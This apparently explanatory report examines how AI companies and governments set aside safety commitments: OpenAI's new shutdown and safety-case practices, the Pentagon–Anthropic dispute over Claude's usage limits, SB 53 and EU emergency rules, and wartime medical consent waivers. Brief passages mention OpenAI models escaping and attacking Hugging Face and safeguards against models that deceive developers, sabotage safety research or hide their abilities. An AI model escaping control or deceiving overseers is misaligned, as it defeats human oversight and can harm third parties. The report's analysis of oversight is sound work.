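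The company has also made it faster to stop a model. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system called Control Room can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on researchers building a stop function into each program. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These changes address the slow shutdown that followed quick detection in September.

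On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the accompanying guidelines. The team in charge of a run writes the safety case, and someone from another team looks for its weaknesses and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all related runs, much as it did in September, if a new problem undermines the safety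 case.

This gives individual leaders more power to stop a run than the Safety Advisory Group has to stop a release. But the leaders all work for OpenAI, and some run the research that a veto would delay. It is also unclear whether the chief executive, who makes all final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, could overrule a veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee and auditors should be able to see enough to check the safety case, but the guidelines do not appear to require their approval before a run starts. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them.

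By November, OpenAI had organised its safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. Moving from research to staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's source code and internal messages. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage.

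OpenAI does not appear to have published yet the framework rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August. The halt rule therefore seems to remain in force with its original wording, and OpenAI could change these new practices without amending the framework.

OpenAI has since proposed that every AI developer be required to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, the property that declined in Astra, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or a way to pass the check.

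## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift two usage limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on what the military could do with its model Claude. In this case a government, rather than an AI company, wanted the exception. Both limits came from Anthropic's usage policy, which covers what customers may do with a model and is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

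### The exceptions Anthropic already made

By June 2024, Anthropic had written contractual exceptions to its general policy for "carefully selected government agencies", according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on disinformation, censorship and the design or use of weapons.

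Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts of this kind if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The clause does not state who at the company makes that judgment, require Anthropic to tell the public, or set an end date. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out*, a commentary on the clause, calls Anthropic the "sole arbiter of adequacy".

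By January 2026 the exceptions for the military had expanded to cover offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

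Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The limits were promises by the military, and Anthropic might never have learned of a breach.

Anthropic also seems to have offered to allow exceptions to the limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic said the military would have to call it "in real time" to get one. Michael had earlier described Anthropic as wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and gave this as one reason to treat the company as a security risk. If Michael's account is right, the offer was badly designed for a military customer, because commanders would not know in advance whether Anthropic would grant an exception. With a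 flat ban, they could plan to use another tool.

### From "all lawful uses" to a ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

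Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, the day the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

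Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demand on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He had argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one rested on Anthropic being a danger to national security and the other on Claude being essential to it.

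President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (on 5 March according to the district court, or 6 March according to the appeals court). Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, pointed out that the letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement because it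 affected customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The government never carried out its other threat, to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped that option by 27 February in favour of the designation and the ban. Whether the Act could be used this way is still an open legal question. If it could, a president might be able to impose an exception that a company has refused to grant.

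Congress passed the Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The Act lets the president require companies to put orders needed for national defence ahead of other work, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Its other main powers, which don't compel companies to act, let the president offer loans and incentives to increase production and set up voluntary agreements with industry.

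That power is clearest for ordinary goods. The president could make a steel mill fill the army's order before a carmaker's. It is less clear that the president could make the mill sell on terms it has never offered, or develop a new alloy. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) draws a similar distinction between two demands the government might have made of Anthropic.

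The milder demand would be for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this is the same product whatever the contract says. Anthropic could reply that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude, so the government is asking for a new product, which the Act does not clearly let it demand.

The more extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its trained-in safety behaviour. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could still argue from the Act's text, which defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Courts might reject that argument under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance.

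Meeting the milder demand would have given Hegseth most of what he wanted, since the two limits were purely contractual. It might not have given him everything, because a model can refuse a request that the contract permits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

Some members of Congress objected to using the Act at all. Senator Elizabeth Warren said lawmakers had not passed it to help the administration "extort American companies", and warned that this use would destroy its bipartisan support (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

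### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
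| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Position in late November | Ruling in effect | Exclusion in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive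 measures, as the law required. She gave weight to the government's abandoned threat against Anthropic too, because a company essential to national security is an unlikely saboteur.

On 8 April the appeals court had refused to block the other designation while it considered the case. It did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it ruled for the government, in an opinion quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a risk even if it restricted Claude "with noble intentions". It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not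 keep using an old one forever. It also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

The government also used an emergency exception. The 2018 law normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but the Pentagon claimed urgency and excluded Anthropic first. It sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response, and refused on 3 June to change its decision. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping advance notice of the parallel designation. The email of 4 March supports Lin's view, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to tell Anthropic that a deal was close if it considered the company an urgent danger.

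Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, arguing that the 2018 law covers deceptive subversion and not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

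For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all other business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI listed three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract language it published begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow without its two exceptions.

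OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* bases the company's confidence that the limits will hold on the contract, existing law and policy, its own technical safeguards, and the involvement of its staff. The models also run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* describes as a central condition. This would keep a model off a drone's onboard computer, though a model in the cloud could presumably still choose targets for a connected drone.

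OpenAI argues that this arrangement offers better protection than relying mainly on a usage policy, as it says other companies have done. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop a forbidden use. But OpenAI also relies on existing law and policy, which the government can change, and outsiders cannot check the other protections. The Intercept (2026) told its readers not to expect proof. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

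The Pentagon's treatment of the two companies is hard to reconcile with its stated fear that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic had no access to deployed models, while OpenAI, by its own account, keeps its safeguards running and its staff involved, which probably gives it more ability to intervene. The Pentagon may have cared more about who had formal authority than about who could technically stop the model. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

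### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights because they answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a company's executives do not. Lawmakers already decide when the armed forces need exceptions to civilian rules, such as the power to waive soldiers' consent to unapproved treatments. If each supplier added its own rules, commanders would have to work out in the middle of an operation which ones applied. The appeals court took this worry seriously, and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

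The Pentagon was also concerned because Anthropic had reportedly asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

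Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier may decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, especially when it knows better than the customer how the product fails. A parachute maker who refuses to certify a parachute for a heavier load isn't making a military decision. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic was also judging questions of rights and whether the law was adequate. A company may refuse on those grounds too, but its technical expertise gives it no special authority on rights or the law.

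Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (WFMD). If so, the limits would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and Anthropic would have gained little by insisting on them. The disagreement matters in practice only for conduct that is lawful, or that the government considers lawful, but that Anthropic considers wrong or unsafe. Allowing "all lawful uses" would let the government decide those cases.

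Both principles can hold if the government buys from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin stressed that it was free to choose one. The argument from democratic authority is therefore a good reason to drop Anthropic from military systems. It is a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work, because that work did not affect who controlled military operations.

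### No time limit on either side

Neither side appears to have proposed a temporary exception. The Pentagon wanted permanent access for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare concerned "what today's technology can safely and reliably do", so it could lapse as models improve. But the company does not appear to have proposed a test of reliability or a date for reviewing the limit. Its objection to surveillance could end only if the law changed or Anthropic changed its mind. The two sides could have tried to negotiate a narrower agreement, such as permission for one kind of operation for ninety days, with a report to Congress and automatic expiry.

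The government's orders set a deadline only for removing Claude, and the designation has no end date. Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the Pentagon. The Pentagon refused the appeal in June, so Anthropic could then regain its place only through the courts or a new agreement. On 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The government was less consistent in practice, since the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April.

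The government told Lin's court it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's actions just by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February.

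## What the law says when a company departs from its framework

Until 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though the companies still write those frameworks, including the exceptions.

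### The duty to comply

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent much larger disasters.

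The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. But the Act sets no thresholds or safeguards itself, so a company could lawfully publish a weak framework and follow it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to check their claims. It lists the frameworks' level of detail as one of California's choices in implementing the law.

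Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The hypothetical company that cut its outside testing from thirty days to ten on a Monday and released its model on the Tuesday could apparently wait about four weeks after the release before publishing the amendment. California's attorney general might argue that the old version binds the company until the new one is public, and the Act doesn't settle the point.

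The company must publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misunderstands its framework can still be in breach of it.

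The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The Act provides no other specific remedy for breaking a framework, so a company could pay the penalty without a court ordering it to restore the safeguard.

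### Whether a written exception is a breach

SB 53 has no provision on exceptions that a company writes into its own framework. The most natural reading is that a company complies if it invokes an exception and meets the exception's conditions. No court appears to have ruled on this.

On that reading, the law makes the conditions of a well-drafted exception enforceable. If a binding framework contained OpenAI's competitor clause, the company could lawfully lower its safeguards, but it would break the law if it did so without publicly acknowledging the change. The attorney general could also ask what OpenAI had done to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's model was dangerous. Karnofsky's short clause has a single condition, so it would leave the attorney general almost nothing to enforce.

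The six ways of setting a promise aside would probably fare as follows.

| What the company does | Probable position under SB 53 | Public explanation required by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a written exception | Lawful if it meets its own conditions | None specifically |
| Overrides its safety advisers | Lawful if the framework gives the decision-maker that power | None specifically |
| Suspends a safeguard | A breach unless the framework allows it | None specifically |
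| Amends the framework | Lawful | New text and justification within 30 days, if the change is material |
| Reads a rule narrowly | Depends on whether a court accepts the reading | None specifically |
| Breaks the rule openly | A breach | None specifically, but it may not claim to have complied |

A company must give reasons only when it amends its framework. This gives a company that wants to avoid explaining itself some incentive to write broad exceptions in advance and use those instead of amending the text. The report due at each release limits this incentive a little, because a summary that concealed a major departure could be misleading.

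California rejected one form of the marginal risk argument. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model's answer if much the same information is already public from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Getting the same answer from a rival's chatbot doesn't qualify it for this exclusion, but the definition doesn't stop a company from considering rivals when it chooses its safeguards.

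The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a supplier to remove a safeguard that its framework promised, California probably couldn't penalise the supplier for removing it. A contract that merely permitted all lawful uses might not create a strict conflict, because the supplier could keep the safeguard and still perform the contract. The Act also does not apply where federal law preempts it, which might matter if a president used the Defense Production Act against an AI company.

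### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each separated their legally enforceable framework from their better-known policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and also summarizes for the public the framework it keeps under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says its better-known policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

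Anthropic made the same division shortly before SB 53 took effect. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains "our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

There are reasonable arguments for this. A company would set fewer ambitious goals if it faced a penalty for each one it missed, and a policy written to satisfy regulators in two jurisdictions is a poor place to try out new ideas. The drawback is that courts may be unable to enforce the promises most people have heard of.

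OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not include the competitor clause from its Preparedness Framework. Whatever its rivals do, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. This is stricter on paper than the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI still has plenty of discretion, because its assessments may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models", and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment".

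OpenAI's SB 53 framework also omits the duty to halt development of a Critical model, though it allows OpenAI to approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. It applies mainly to released models, and to internal use only in some cases. So even if OpenAI broke its halt rule in August 2026 by continuing some work on Astra, the attorney general would struggle to treat that as a breach of the framework.

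The chief executive can probably still overrule the safety advisers. The new document doesn't set out this power, but it refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

The ban on misleading statements can still apply to the voluntary policies, because it covers anything a developer claims about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document the claim appears in. A company that told the public it was following its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could face a penalty. OpenAI also writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices, so the attorney general could argue that they should be read together.

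Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework lists the risks covered, the capability tiers, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents. It doesn't mention the competitor exception that the company's scaling policy contained at the time. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months after the law took effect, the company dropped its general commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable. It did so openly and gave reasons, and SB 53 would have required little more even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework.

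The division also matters for lapses. Anthropic's contractor chats lacked weapons filters for eleven months, a period that extended into 2026, when California's SB 53 was in force. Whether this violated the law would depend on what the compliance framework promised about contractors, not on the scaling policy that most critics quote.

### An exception by interpretation

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards OpenAI announced included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

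The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that some required safeguards were missing. It argued that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the model itself once the model is rated High in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal document, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding.

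OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It considered the wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

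Critics disputed both the reading and the evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if a company finds its rule unclear, it should clarify the rule before a release.

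OpenAI may be right about what the drafters meant. A model that can hack but can't act alone for long is less likely to cause harm on its own initiative, so it would make sense to require the safeguards only when a model has both abilities. OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as having reached the cyber threshold because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it accepted that it had no definitive test, relied on substitutes, and concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the safeguards would have been required.

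This narrow reading worked much like a written exception. OpenAI invoked it, the condition was a lack of long-range autonomy, and the public learned of it from a safety report on the day of release. The rule would presumably apply again once a model showed enough autonomy, though OpenAI would also judge when that had happened. If OpenAI had amended the framework to add the words "in conjunction with", SB 53 would have required it to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI instead called the change a clarification, which avoided the question of whether it was a material modification.

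The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any outcome since. Other developers therefore have no guidance on whether they may resolve an ambiguity in their own favour. The lack of an announced outcome also lends some support to Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston's complaint that SB 53 sets a very low floor because it only requires a company to choose a plan, be honest about it and not violate it.

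### Incidents and enforcement

A company doesn't have to notify California when it departs from its framework. It must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

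Under these definitions, SB 53 did not cover the most prominent incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

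Even reported incidents stay largely out of public view, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2027. If a company quietly suspends its framework, the attorney general is more likely to learn of it from an employee. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to deal with safety incidents if they report a violation. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

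California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He had also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He has another source of authority in that investigation, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with his office when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Such an agreement is harder to escape than a framework if the company can't amend it alone.

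New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Both require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and to justify material changes, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. But New York's maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Three violations could cost a company up to $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office may be able to clarify matters that SB 53 leaves open, such as when a new interpretation counts as a change.

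### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, to be acceptable. The developer applies its own criteria, so the commitment depends on its judgment, much as OpenAI's release rule does.

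Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI applies the code by recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model as appropriate. This is a better way to restore a rule than any in the competitor clauses, because the company has to consider, before it goes ahead, what would change its mind.

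OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it hasn't followed the framework, it must draw up and carry out a remediation plan, and update the framework "as appropriate". The update could tighten a rule that staff had found too easy to ignore, or relax the rule to match what they were doing.

At OpenAI, any of several senior officials can propose an update to its framework, and the legal department oversees the process. The company presents material updates to its board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which does not require their approval. It publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, the same deadline that California law sets.

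### Article 46 and emergency use

Article 46 of the AI Act contains an exception for emergencies, but it applies to "high-risk" AI systems, not to company frameworks. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is for, and the category includes tools that identify people by their faces or rank emergency calls. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

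Under RGPD's *Article 46*, a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products in an EU country, can allow a specific system into use there before the assessment is finished, given a "duly justified request" and exceptional reasons. The permitted reasons, which do not include keeping up with a competitor, are public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, and the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.

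The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, which must happen without undue delay. The article sets no maximum length. The authority may grant the request only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception delays the formal proof of safety but does not lower the standard. The authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission then finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

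Police and civil protection agencies can act even faster in an urgent case involving public security, or a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They may start using a system without authorisation, provided they request it during or after use without undue delay. The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for health and safety. If the authority refuses authorisation, the agency must stop using the system immediately and discard all results and outputs.

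Suppose a flood overwhelms a city's emergency line, and on Monday the civil protection agency switches on an AI system that ranks calls by urgency. The agency requests authorisation on Tuesday, and the authority refuses on Thursday. The agency must turn the system off that day and delete its rankings, although it can't undo its earlier decisions about where to send ambulances. The risk of losing everything the system produced still gives an agency a reason to ask early and to use the urgent route sparingly. None of the AI companies' exception clauses would require a company to give up what it had gained from an unjustified departure.

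The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left Article 46 unchanged but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, so there is little to waive under Article 46 until those rules apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law.

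## Consent rules in the Second World War and the Gulf War

Governments wrote emergency exceptions into medical rules long before anyone wrote them for AI, and some of the most revealing concern soldiers. These are exceptions to informed consent, the rule that a doctor may not test a treatment on people, or give them an unapproved one, until they understand what it is and agree to it. A waiver of consent officially allows the doctor to go ahead without that agreement.

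The 1940s offer only a loose comparison with AI companies, because American researchers had almost no formal consent rules to suspend. No federal rule required them to get consent, and the ethics committees that must now approve research on people before it begins barely existed. Researchers instead set aside a custom of asking for consent, which Kelly (2023), in *Enhanced Engagement*, traces in US military research to Walter Reed's yellow fever studies in Cuba in 1900. The Gulf War of 1991 is a much closer match, because the military then faced a written rule, a regulator and committees that had to approve any departure from the rule.

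### Prisoners, orphans and the war effort

In 1941 the US government created the Committee on Medical Research to organise work on the diseases and injuries that were putting troops out of action. During the war it recommended about 600 research proposals, many involving human subjects, and spent roughly $25 million.

Malaria was a priority because it disabled so many soldiers in the Pacific. At Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois, doctors exposed prisoners to malaria-carrying mosquitoes and then tested drugs on them. More than 400 prisoners took part. Two other penitentiaries hosted similar studies (Stobbe, 2011, *Past medical testing on humans revealed*).

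The Stateville prisoners signed statements that they had volunteered without duress, though a prisoner who hopes for parole has an obvious reason to volunteer. Defence lawyers for the Nazi doctors tried at Nuremberg cited Stateville. The American physician Andrew Ivy, a prosecution witness, replied that the prisoners had consented. An Illinois committee chaired by Ivy reviewed the ethics of the study only after the war, and called the arrangements ideal. Later commentators have increasingly treated the study as an abuse.

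Officials debated consent in advance for a study of gonorrhoea. In 1942 Joseph Moore, a specialist in venereal disease, asked the committee's chairman, A. N. Richards, whether researchers could deliberately infect people. Richards said they could, provided the subjects were volunteers who had been fully informed of the risks and had signed a statement. The statement also had to waive any claim for damages, so it protected the researchers as well as the subjects.

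The study took place at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, in 1943 and 1944. The 241 volunteers each received $100 and a letter of commendation for the parole board. The researchers wanted to test ways of preventing the disease but gave up because they could not infect people reliably enough. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues re-examined the study almost seventy years later.

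Nobody seems to have applied Richards's standard to research on dysentery, another disease that spread quickly among troops. Researchers funded by the same committee injected experimental dysentery vaccines into children at an Ohio orphanage and residents of institutions for people with intellectual disabilities in Illinois and New Jersey. Some injections caused high fevers and vomiting. Many of these people could not have given valid consent, and there is little sign that anyone worried about their consent.

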